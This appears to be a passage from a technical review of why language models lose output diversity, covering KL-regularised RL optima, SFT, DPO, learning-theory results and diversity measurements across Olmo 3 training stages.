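For a model with a width of 4,096, the idealised limit is 2,048 equally likely next tokens. Few sentences have close to that many equally good next words. The limit applies to each token separately, so it does not cap the number of whole answers. If an answer takes 20 steps with five valid options at each, there are 5²⁰ possible answers, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. By the same idealised theorem, a width of 10 would be enough at every step.

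For storage, the number of valid answers matters less than how compactly the network can represent what makes them valid. Suppose each answer has 20 tokens, with five valid options at each position. These answers pass through about 2.4 × 10¹³ different partial texts. Even a network with a trillion weights could not store an unrelated set of valid tokens for each of these contexts, but it doesn't need to if the options follow a pattern. For example, if the five options at a given position are the same whatever came before, 20 stored distributions cover every answer.

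In the OLMo-2 test, one simple pattern of this kind was repetition within a text. The two models agreed closely in some contexts that seemed very rare. In 61% of these contexts, the next token completed a two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same text, compared with 11% elsewhere. A general ability to copy earlier text is enough to make these predictions, so the models didn't have to store each context separately.

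When a model does lack the capacity to represent every alternative accurately, it assigns the wrong probabilities, and small errors compound over a long answer. Suppose a model gives one of five valid tokens a probability of 0.1 when it should be 0.2. An answer that needs such a token at ten steps becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely than it should be. The answer still has a nonzero probability, but it may not appear in a practical number of samples. If the model instead gives 1% of its probability to invalid tokens at every step, only about 37% of its 100-token answers will be entirely valid.

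Post-training can correct both kinds of error without widening the network, if the network can represent the corrected probabilities. But more capacity doesn't guarantee more variety after post-training, and some experiments find worse collapse in larger models.

### Base models against their own training data

If base models already produce less variety than their training text, post-training can't be responsible for all the narrowness of the final model. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested for this loss of variety in OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three families of open models with public training data. They took prefixes of three to five tokens from the data and compared the real continuations, of two to four tokens, with the models' continuations.

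A corpus usually has too few continuations of any one prefix to estimate an entropy for it. Wu and Farnia therefore pool many pairs of prefixes and continuations and use a conditional version of the Vendi Score. They build one matrix, K_X, from the similarities between prefixes. In another, K_XY, each entry is the similarity between two prefixes multiplied by the similarity between their continuations. With H as the eigenvalue entropy used in the Vendi Score, the conditional score is:

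exp[H(K_XY / n) − H(K_X / n)]

The subtraction is meant to remove the variety that comes from the prefixes themselves. These are the scores for 20,000 pairs and models of about 1 billion parameters:

| Source of continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Model, sampling from its full distribution | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Model, top-p sampling at 0.9 | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
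| Model, always taking the most probable token | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

Truncation widens the gap, but it can't be the whole cause, because scores remain 8% to 12% below the training data's when the models sample from their full distributions. The gap also appeared in OLMo-3-7B and in Pythia models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It tends to be smaller with longer prefixes. With full sampling, GPT-Neo scored 11% below the data when it continued 8-token prefixes for 64 tokens, while OLMo scored only 1.5% below when it continued 32-token prefixes for 16 tokens.

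The image generators in the study also scored lower than real images. For 20,000 captions from the MS-COCO dataset, real images scored 40.5 and images from the text-to-image model SDXL scored 30.3. Four generators that produce images from a category label, such as a type of animal, also scored lower than the real photographs in ImageNet.

The score depends on more than the number of continuations per prefix, because the measure treats similar prefixes as partly the same and counts differences between their continuations as variety. In the bottom row of the table, OLMo always takes the most probable token, so it gives exactly one continuation per prefix, yet it scores 219. A low score may therefore mean that the model offers fewer continuations for each prefix, or that it gives similar continuations to different prefixes.

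### Can a model have both too much entropy and too little variety?

The two studies appear to disagree. Zucchet and colleagues found that a small transformer's distributions had too much entropy, while Wu and Farnia found that larger models' outputs had too little.

Decoding doesn't explain the difference, because Zucchet and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model, and Wu and Farnia's gap remains without truncation. The fact that one study looks at single tokens and the other at whole continuations doesn't explain much either. The entropy of a continuation is the sum of the average entropies of its tokens, so if every token had too much entropy, the continuation normally would too.

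The difference in measures is a better explanation. Suppose ten similar prefixes each have a single correct next word that none of the others share, and a model gives that word a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.5 to a word common to all ten prefixes. For each prefix, the effective number of next words rises from 1 to 2, which is the kind of leakage that Zucchet and colleagues observed. But if we pool the outputs, the effective number falls from 10 to about 6.3, because half of them are now the same word. A measure that treats the ten prefixes as identical would therefore show a loss of variety.

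Both findings could therefore be true of the same model if the leaked probability goes mostly to words that are common everywhere. One result from Wu and Farnia fits this explanation. For OLMo, 71% of the two-token sequences in the real continuations were distinct, compared with 56% in the model's own continuations, sampled from its full distribution. But neither study tested the explanation, and the models differ too much to compare directly. One had 4 million parameters and learned from artificial text with a known rule, while the others were hundreds of times larger and learned from natural text.

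Leakage can also hide narrowing within a single context. Suppose ten words are equally valid and a model gives 2% of its probability to 1,990 invalid ones, spread evenly. The effective number rises from 10 to 12.3, although the model has gained no valid alternatives. If it also narrows its spread over the valid words to an effective number of 8, the total is 9.9, and the entropy looks almost correct. Entropy alone can't separate these cases, so a study of base models should also measure how much probability falls on valid outputs.

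Wu and Farnia also tried to recover some of the missing variety by reweighting. They generated ten continuations per prefix and adjusted their weights to increase the conditional score, while keeping the overall distribution close to the original. In OLMo this raised the score by about 3%, from 366 to 377. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because the set-up differs. The increase shows that the model had already produced some varied continuations and given them too little weight, but the gain is small.

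### Covering all valid outputs without producing invalid ones

Even a network of unlimited size would have to learn from a finite number of examples. A branch of learning theory studies what this implies for output variety, without considering model size.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, treat a language as a set of strings. The true language, K, is one of a possibly infinite list of candidates. An adversary reveals the strings of K one at a time, and after some finite point the algorithm must produce only new strings that belong to K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that there is an algorithm that succeeds for every countable list of candidates. At first, its range includes invalid strings. Later it keeps shrinking its range to stay inside K, and so gives up valid strings too.

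They left open whether an algorithm could avoid this loss. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answer the question for examples drawn at random from K. They call a generator consistent if the probability that it can output anything other than unseen strings of K goes to zero as the number of examples grows. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen string of K goes to one. They prove that, for most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models, including next-token predictors, cannot have both properties.

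Suppose, for example, that the true language is either all the positive integers or all of them except one, and we don't know which. After any finite number of examples, infinitely many integers have yet to appear. If one integer is forbidden, a generator that includes all the unseen integers will always include the forbidden one. A generator that leaves out only the smallest unseen integer will eventually be exactly right in that case, because every smaller integer will eventually appear and the forbidden one never will. But if nothing is forbidden, this generator will always leave out a valid integer. More examples don't reveal whether an integer is forbidden, since one that hasn't appeared may just not have come up yet.

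The example also shows how strict this definition of breadth is. A generator could produce only integers larger than any it has seen. Once it has seen an integer larger than the forbidden number, all its outputs are valid, and at any moment it misses only finitely many smaller integers. It still lacks breadth, because breadth requires it to be able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen.

*Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) measures breadth by density, roughly the long-run share of the true language that a generator covers. The even numbers, for example, have a density of one half among the integers. Earlier algorithms could end up with a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei give an algorithm whose outputs always have a density above zero, so a generator can avoid invalid outputs without giving up nearly all the valid ones.

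These theorems don't transfer directly to language models, because they concern only which strings are in the support. The softmax gives every string some probability, so without truncation a language model always has breadth and is never consistent. (Some image generators can give an image exactly zero probability, and separate bounds apply to the support of adversarial ones.) In practice, the trade-off for a language model is in how much probability it gives to valid and invalid strings, or in which strings remain after truncation.

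The impossibility result also assumes that the learner sees only valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner that also sees strings labelled as invalid can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable collection. In the example with integers, the generator could include every number it hadn't seen marked as forbidden. Pre-training provides no such labels, but post-training can, and Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that its feedback could reduce invalid outputs and limit mode collapse.

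Whether real feedback does this depends on what the labels mean. In preference tuning, the rejected response is often valid but less popular with the annotators. If training treats it as invalid, the model loses breadth without becoming more consistent. The failed attempts in RLVR are closer to the theorem's negative examples, because a program has found them to be wrong. But the theorem's algorithm is designed to keep every string it has no reason to exclude, while standard RLVR gives a correct answer the same reward whether or not the model could also have produced other correct ones.

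## What do the training objectives do to the distribution?

A network's capacity limits which distributions it can represent, and the training objective determines which of them is optimal. For reward maximisation with a KL penalty, the optimal distribution has an exact formula. It only reweights outputs the original model could already produce, but the reweighting can be strong enough to remove almost all variety or to make a one-in-a-billion output common.

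### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability of response y before training, p(y) its probability afterwards and R(y) its reward. In RLHF, p₀ usually belongs to the SFT model, not to the original base model. The objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

J = Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence of p from p₀, and β is its weight, so a smaller β allows more change. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this weight, including *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026).)

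To find the best p, define a distribution that multiplies each starting probability by exp(R(y)/β):

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives R(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, p₀ cancels:

J = β log Z − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p\*(y))

The first term does not depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of p from p\*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so p\* is the only optimum. For any two responses a and b, Z cancels as well:

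p\*(a) / p\*(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

The new odds between two outputs are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on their difference in reward and on β, so this is exact reweighting.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimum is the starting distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive, and a text with a 50% chance of being inoffensive keeps half its weight before rescaling. At β = 0.1, the evidence counts ten times, so the same text keeps 0.5^10, or about a thousandth, of its weight.

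Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward were a perfect measure of what people want and the training explored every possible response. They credit the penalty with allowing RLHF to preserve the original model's fluency and diversity. How much it preserves depends on β.

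### Equal rewards, small gaps and very rare outputs

Suppose a model gives two answers in the ratio 60:40. If both earn the same reward, as correct answers in RLVR usually do, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 60:40 for every value of β.

Now suppose the first answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the second's. At β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 are multiplied by e, or about 2.72, which gives about 80:20. At β = 0.01, they are multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which gives about 33,000:1. A user who then draws 1,000 samples will probably never see the second answer, although its reward is only slightly lower.

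The same exponential can make a very rare output common. For example, suppose an output has a starting probability of 10⁻⁹ and a reward 1 higher than that of every other output. At β = 0.05, its weight is 10⁻⁹ × e²⁰, or about 0.49, against a total of about 1 for everything else, so it ends up with roughly a third of the probability. The starting model would need about three billion samples for a 95% chance of producing it at least once, while the optimal model would need eight. By the definitions used here, reweighting has produced expansion at any ordinary sampling budget.

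The formula puts almost no limit on how much the odds can change. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies them by about 10⁴³⁴. But training would reach this optimum only if it could evaluate every possible response. In practice, reinforcement learning cannot reward an output that the model never samples, and a theorem makes this limit precise for RLVR.

These cases treat each answer as a single output with a single reward. If an answer stands for a class of many texts, the formula multiplies the class's probability by the average of exp(R/β) over its members. The best-scoring members can dominate that average. If 1% of the texts in a class score 0.1 above the rest, then at β = 0.01 that 1% gets more than 99% of the class's probability. A learned reward model, which gives slightly different scores to nearly every text, can therefore cause narrowing within an idea as well as between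 ideas.

### When the target has only one peak

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the formula for the odds to argue that diversity collapse is often what the objective specifies, so better optimisation would not prevent it. They call a solution multimodal if all high-reward outputs have a high probability, and they argue that common settings rule out such solutions.

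One such setting is a weak penalty with varied rewards. They describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the better output's probability relative to the other's by more than 10⁴³. The optimal distribution then puts almost all its probability on the top-scoring output and any that tie with it.

In the other setting, rewards are equal but starting probabilities are very unequal. If one correct method is a thousand times as likely as another before training, it still is at the optimum. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't change this ratio. This explains why RLVR does not add variety among correct answers, but it doesn't explain any loss of variety, because a model that starts with two correct methods at 60:40 still has them at 60:40 at the optimum.

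When the rarer output has the higher reward, β decides which output the target favours. The two are equally likely when:

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in starting log-probability)

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy model with 100 possible outputs. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a starting log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a starting log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the more probable peak changes at a β of about 0.13, and in the trained distribution it changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

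Adding an entropy bonus with weight η changes the result for equal rewards. The appendix to their paper shows that the optimum then raises the starting probabilities to the power β/(β + η) and divides the rewards by β + η. When η equals β, a 60:40 split between equally good answers becomes about 55:45. But the bonus flattens the whole starting distribution, so it also narrows the starting gap in probability between sensible text and nonsense.

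*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to argue the opposite, that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. Its proof shows only that every output keeps a probability above zero, which can still be too low for the output to appear in practice.

### What forward and reverse KL explain

The usual explanation for lost diversity is the direction of the KL divergence. When we fit a model to a target distribution, reverse KL averages log(model / target) over the model's own samples, so it mainly penalises outputs that are unlikely under the target. Forward KL averages log(target / model) over samples from the target, so it mainly penalises the model for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the target. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse in reinforcement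 learning for reasoning to reverse KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the textbook picture assumes a model too simple to match its target. A single bell curve cannot fit a distribution with two peaks, so minimizing reverse KL places it on one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it across both. A flexible enough model can match both peaks exactly, which brings either divergence to zero. If the target has one dominant peak, a perfect fit will reproduce that peak whichever divergence is minimized.

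The account also tends to run together two different divergences. The penalty measures the distance from the starting model. The derivation above shows that the whole objective is equivalent to minimising a second reverse KL, which measures the distance from p\*. Reversing the penalty does not turn the second divergence into a forward KL. It changes the target to a different kind of distribution:

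p(y) = β p₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. With equal rewards, this formula also leaves the starting odds unchanged. With unequal rewards, the two penalties can give very different results. For the earlier example, with starting odds of 60:40 and a reward gap of 0.1, the less rewarded answer ends up with these shares:

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
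|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.003% | 3.8% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴²% | 0.4% |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a forward penalty cannot prevent concentration in general. After training, the combined share of all strategies except the best is at most β/Δ times its starting value, where Δ is the smallest reward gap between the best strategy and any other. In the middle row of the table, this bound is 4%.

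GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the starting probabilities matter more than the direction of the KL. That holds by their standard, since neither penalty gives both answers a high probability at β = 0.001. It is less convincing as a claim about whether sampling can still produce both answers, because 1,000 samples would have a 98% chance of including the second answer with the forward penalty and practically no chance with the reverse penalty. The direction can therefore matter a great deal to someone who draws many samples, which supports the argument by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) that RLVR research has neglected alternatives to reverse KL. However, keeping more alternatives doesn't always help. In an experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse penalty worked better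 for math, probably because the forward one kept entropy higher than was useful.

### Policy gradients without a penalty

RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that the link to reverse KL holds only if training includes the KL penalty, and that some RLVR training leaves it out. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the KL term only opposes this pressure.

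Even with a penalty, training may not end at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. At the optimum, the model would have kept its original odds. But with ordinary rewards, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model had favoured. A run that settled on 2 would have reversed the original preference, which cannot happen at the optimum when rewards are equal. To explain such results, we have to look at the path training takes.

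Consider a model with three possible answers and no penalty. Two are correct, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is wrong, with a probability of 0.6. Each answer has its own softmax score, or logit. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, draws an answer and, if it earns a reward, raises that answer's logit relative to the others. Averaged over possible draws, the change in an answer's logit is proportional to:

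pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

Here pᵢ is the answer's probability and rᵢ its reward. The average reward is 0.4, because the model is right 40% of the time.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Average push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Rare correct answer | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Wrong answer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 |

Both correct answers gain probability at first, but the common one gets an average update three times as large because the model draws it three times as often. This raises its probability relative to the rare one, which makes the next difference between their updates larger. If we apply these average updates until the wrong answer is down to 1%, the common correct answer has 95% and the rare one 4%. Their ratio has gone from 3:1 to about 24:1, whereas the optimum with a KL penalty would have kept it at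 3:1.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, offer a proof that such training ends in complete collapse. The proof covers REINFORCE and GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the average of a group. It assumes any number of equally good answers and one bad answer, each with its own logit. By their theorem, if the step size is small enough and there is no KL penalty, the probability of one good answer is certain to go to 1.

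Dang and colleagues first show that the bad answer disappears. Each update either lowers its logit or leaves it unchanged. They then consider whichever good answer is currently most likely. On average, an update never favours a less likely good answer over this one, and random draws keep changing their relative probabilities. They argue that the odds against the most likely answer therefore shrink on average at every step, until the alternatives disappear.

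This last step has a gap as printed. Let u be the leader's gain in log-odds over a rival in one update. The paper shows that the average of exp(u) is above 1, but the conclusion requires the average of exp(−u) to be below 1, which does not follow. When only two correct answers remain, each REINFORCE update changes their log-odds by zero on average. The log-odds still move far from an even split, so one answer usually has nearly all the probability, but the favourite can change over time. This simple model therefore does tend to collapse, and the three-answer example doesn't depend on the disputed step, but the claim that one answer wins permanently needs a better proof.

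Dang and colleagues also prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the correct answers keep their original proportions relative to one another, which agrees with the formula for equal rewards. This training can preserve the existing variety among correct answers, but it can't make their proportions more even.

### Why supervised fine-tuning is different

SFT trains on example responses instead of a reward, and its ideal result doesn't depend on the starting model. Let q(y) be the share of response y among the examples for a prompt, and p(y) the probability the model gives it. The training loss is the average of −log p(y) over those examples, which equals the forward KL from q to p plus a constant. The loss is lowest when p = q, whatever the base model's distribution p₀ was. If 10% of the examples use a method that the base model used with probability 10⁻⁹, the ideal SFT model uses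 it 10% of the time.

The size of the updates shows why SFT can make the new method more likely in practice. In a model with one logit per answer, SFT pushes each logit in proportion to q(y) − p(y), which is about 0.1 for the new method. With REINFORCE, the push on the same output would average about 10⁻⁹, even if that output earned the full reward and every other output earned nothing. SFT's push is a hundred million times as large because the training data supplies the example, so the model doesn't have to sample it first.

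This advantage disappears when the examples come from the model itself. Some methods sample many answers, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them. These examples follow the model's own distribution with the errors removed, so the ideal result is again reweighting. In the three-answer example, a single round with unlimited samples would give the two correct answers probabilities of 75% and 25%.

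SFT can just as easily narrow the range of outputs. Forward KL pushes the model to cover the target, but the target here is the set of training examples, not everything the base model could do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, makes a similar point about forgetting. In its illustration, SFT moves probability away from the old behaviour to cover the new data, even though we might expect a mass-covering objective to preserve old abilities. Dierking and colleagues note that, in the extreme case of a dataset with one response per prompt, the ideal solution gives that response a probability of 1. Equally good alternatives would then have a probability of 0.

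Real training can move towards this extreme even on new prompts. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for ten passes over about 30,000 rephrased math problems. First-attempt accuracy on the GSM8K test kept improving, while the chance of success within 4 or 32 attempts peaked much earlier. Across 100 samples per problem, the model increasingly repeated one final answer and one sequence of arithmetic operations. Averaging the final weights with those of an early checkpoint reversed most of the decline in multi-attempt success. The researchers suggest that overconfidence is responsible, by analogy with a simple classifier. Once the classifier separates all its training examples, further training keeps increasing its weights and pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

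### DPO and its ideal optimum

DPO has the same ideal optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty. The derivation uses the formula for p\* in reverse. If p is the optimal model for some reward, that reward must equal β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant. DPO assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response a to response b is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards, so for each pair in which a won, the loss is:

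loss = log(1 + exp(−βm)), where m = log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))

Here m is the change in the log-odds between the two responses. If annotators compare the same pair many times and choose a 75% of the time, the loss is lowest when βm = log 3. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the original odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A 75% preference therefore nearly eliminates the less popular response, even when DPO reaches its optimum.

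In practice, most pairs have only one label. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as m grows, so no finite m minimizes it. The penalty weight β doesn't limit m, because the implied reward gap grows along with m. Only the end of training or the influence of other pairs limits it, so the final distribution depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

The loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so it can improve while both become less likely. Suppose each starts at 1%, and training takes the preferred one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.001%. At β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.43, even though the preferred response is half as likely as before. The 1.5 percentage points that the two responses lost have gone to others that the annotators may never have compared. The exact optimum would determine the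 probabilities of those responses too, but a finite set of pairs constrains them only weakly.

Like SFT data, DPO's preference pairs can include text from people or other models, so DPO can raise the probability of a response the model would practically never have sampled.

### Effects on prompts outside the training data

All these formulas treat each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt.

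Dierking and colleagues tested how far the effects of training spread to other prompts. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which each answer expressed one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama-3.1 model and a Gemma-4 model towards one side at a time and kept all the questions about work and family for testing. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family. They also shifted towards that side when answering in their own words, although they were trained only on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini had already been through post-training, so its results show the effect of further training rather than of post-training a base model.

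The same spreading could enable a model to produce an output that it has never sampled during reinforcement learning. Suppose a hard problem requires the same kind of step 20 times, and the model takes each one correctly with a probability of 0.35. Its chance of a complete solution is below one in a billion, so it will almost certainly never earn a reward on this problem. If practice on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 0.7, the chance of a complete solution rises to about one in 1,250. Conversely, if training halves the probability of a step because easy problems don't need it, a solution that requires the step 20 times becomes about a million times less likely.

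## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage?

The training objectives allow post-training to remove almost all of a model's variety or almost none, so only measurements can show how much real models lose. In the Olmo 3 models, the full post-training recipe removes about two thirds of the variety in meaning across repeated answers. One version loses most of this variety during SFT, while another loses part during SFT and part during DPO.

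### Earlier attempts to locate the loss

Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared the stages of RLHF and found less variety after the reward step than after SFT. They also reported a trade-off, in which the training that generalised better to new inputs left less diversity. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) separated the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its complete outputs. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently, so the stage that seems responsible for the loss of diversity can depend on which one researchers measure.

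In their review of other studies, Karouzos and colleagues cite research that attributes the loss of diversity to different stages: SFT in reasoning tasks, the reward step in creative tasks and DPO in storytelling.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) chose tasks in which predictability is a handicap. They compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's Instruct versions and with Tülu 3 checkpoints taken after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning.

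One task was to name a random whole number from 0 to 10. Over 1,500 answers per model, the tuned models departed from an even spread at least about ten times as much as the base models, measured by chi-squared. Meta's Instruct models answered "7" most of the time.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a single response, the numbers were spread much more evenly. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions came closer to uniform than the base model by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven options are all different only about 0.15% of the time, and the most common result is three repeats. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every tuned model most often produced none. Asking for a list can therefore bring back the missing numbers, but it doesn't make the model choose them randomly.

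The effect of each stage is clearer in a hide-and-seek game. The model picked one of seven hiding places, and a program with access to the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A model that hid at random would win 86% of the rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 76%, and the Tülu model won 53% after SFT, 35% after DPO and 33% after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO each lowered the win rate by about 20 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by only 2. The 8-billion-parameter models ranked in the same order.

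West and Potts also had people compare four-line poems. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). If the annotators who supply preference data have similar tastes, preference tuning will reward pleasant poems over original ones. But the test covered only 60 poems, so it is weak evidence about creative writing in general.

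### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which descend from one base model by three routes:

- **Think** goes through SFT on reasoning written by two other language models, then DPO, then RLVR.
- **Instruct** starts from the Think model after SFT. It gets a second round of SFT, on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, followed by its own DPO and RLVR. The new examples come from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
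- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in their rewards and in the length of training.

The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including news summaries, programming, math, stories and questions about contested values. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance and averaged over the tasks.

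| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective outputs among 16 responses to about 1.8. The loss varied by task. The final Think model kept 62% of the base model's diversity on geometry problems, but only 20% to 22% on XSum (news articles to summarise), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and PRISM (questions about contested values).

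All these figures are for a sampling temperature of 0.6. At its recommended settings, the base model's mean distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32. This difference is small compared with the drop to 0.12 in the Think model. But the researchers checked only the base model this way, so the gap at other temperatures could be larger or smaller.

RL-Zero kept its variety but performed much worse than the final Think and Instruct models. Its versions answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. When GPT-4.1 mini compared each model's stories with the base model's, it chose RL-Zero's about half the time and those of the final Think and Instruct models 97% of the time. RL-Zero may have kept its variety largely because the training changed little on most tasks.

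One version did change a great deal after longer training on code, solving 66.5% of the short programming problems in HumanEval on the first attempt, up from 1.6% for the base model. The distance among all its outputs was slightly higher than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but the distance among its correct programs alone was lower (0.07 against 0.12). Its useful outputs may therefore have become less diverse, which is not visible in the overall score.

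Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that more specific rewards cause more narrowing. Their RL-Zero version with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the one with code rewards kept 88%. But the longer code run doesn't fit this pattern. On the eight tasks outside reasoning and programming, it kept about 93%, while the shorter code run kept about 83%. With so few runs, chance could explain the ranking.

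### Is the data or the method responsible?

Think and Instruct are trained with the same three methods but lose diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues therefore attribute the loss more to the composition of the training data than to the method.

The second round of SFT in the Instruct route is their best evidence. The model had 38% of the base model's diversity after the first round and 62% after the second, so the −38 in the table is the net change over both rounds. SFT lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another. This fits the theory of SFT, in which an ideally trained model matches the spread of its training examples, whatever model it started from.

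On the median task, the second round restored 40% of the distance the first had removed. It restored 79% to 89% on competition math, TruthfulQA and predicting program output, but 15% or less on stories, contested values and code writing. Diversity fell further on two tasks.

Some of the recovered variety consisted of mistakes. On algebra problems, for example, first-attempt accuracy fell from 76% to 56%. But the mean distance among correct solutions also rose, from 0.05 to 0.11, so the first round's collapse was at least partly reversible. It's unclear from this experiment whether the second round brought back the base model's own variety or added variety from the new examples.

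Dierking and colleagues provide more controlled evidence that the training signal matters. They found that one-sided training on cultural questions narrowed the models' default answers, whether the method was SFT, DPO or RLHF.

DPO removed more diversity from Instruct (23 of 62 points) than from Think (4 of 38). Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the starting point, since Think had little diversity left to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's remaining diversity (about 37%) than of Think's (about 11%). The preference data may account for some of the difference, since Instruct's pairs included multi-turn conversations and preferences judged by GPT models, and Think's did not.

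The comparison doesn't isolate any one feature of the data. The second SFT dataset had more sources, left out the reasoning and added examples of calling external software, and training on it began from a collapsed model. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity not to rely on one or two teacher models for SFT data. This advice is reasonable, but no experiment in the study changed only the number of teachers.

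The two routes also ended at nearly the same level, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues accept that the data had more effect on when and how sharply diversity fell than on its final level. Broadening the SFT data may only delay the loss until DPO.

Reinforcement learning had a small average effect on both routes, although Olmo 3's developers used no KL penalty. In simple models, training without one tends towards collapse if it continues long enough, so Olmo's training may have stopped well before that point. The GSM8K result is closer to the theory, since reinforcement learning removed 37 points of Instruct's diversity after DPO had added 21.

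### Switching off the reasoning

The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which could itself make the answers more uniform. If so, users could recover the lost variety by skipping the reasoning.

To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the model a closed, empty reasoning section so that it went straight to the answer. On most tasks, diversity hardly changed. The mean distance went from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and from 0.091 to 0.102 on contested values, where the base model's was 0.408. On HumanEval, diversity fell by about half. The researchers conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights, not the output format. This makes sense, because SFT trained the same weights to write both the reasoning and the answers, and those weights still produce the answer when the reasoning is missing.

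They also state that removing the reasoning never restored diversity, but their own results for summaries contradict this:

| Summarisation task | Think | Think without reasoning | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.353 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.279 |
| XSum | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.451 |

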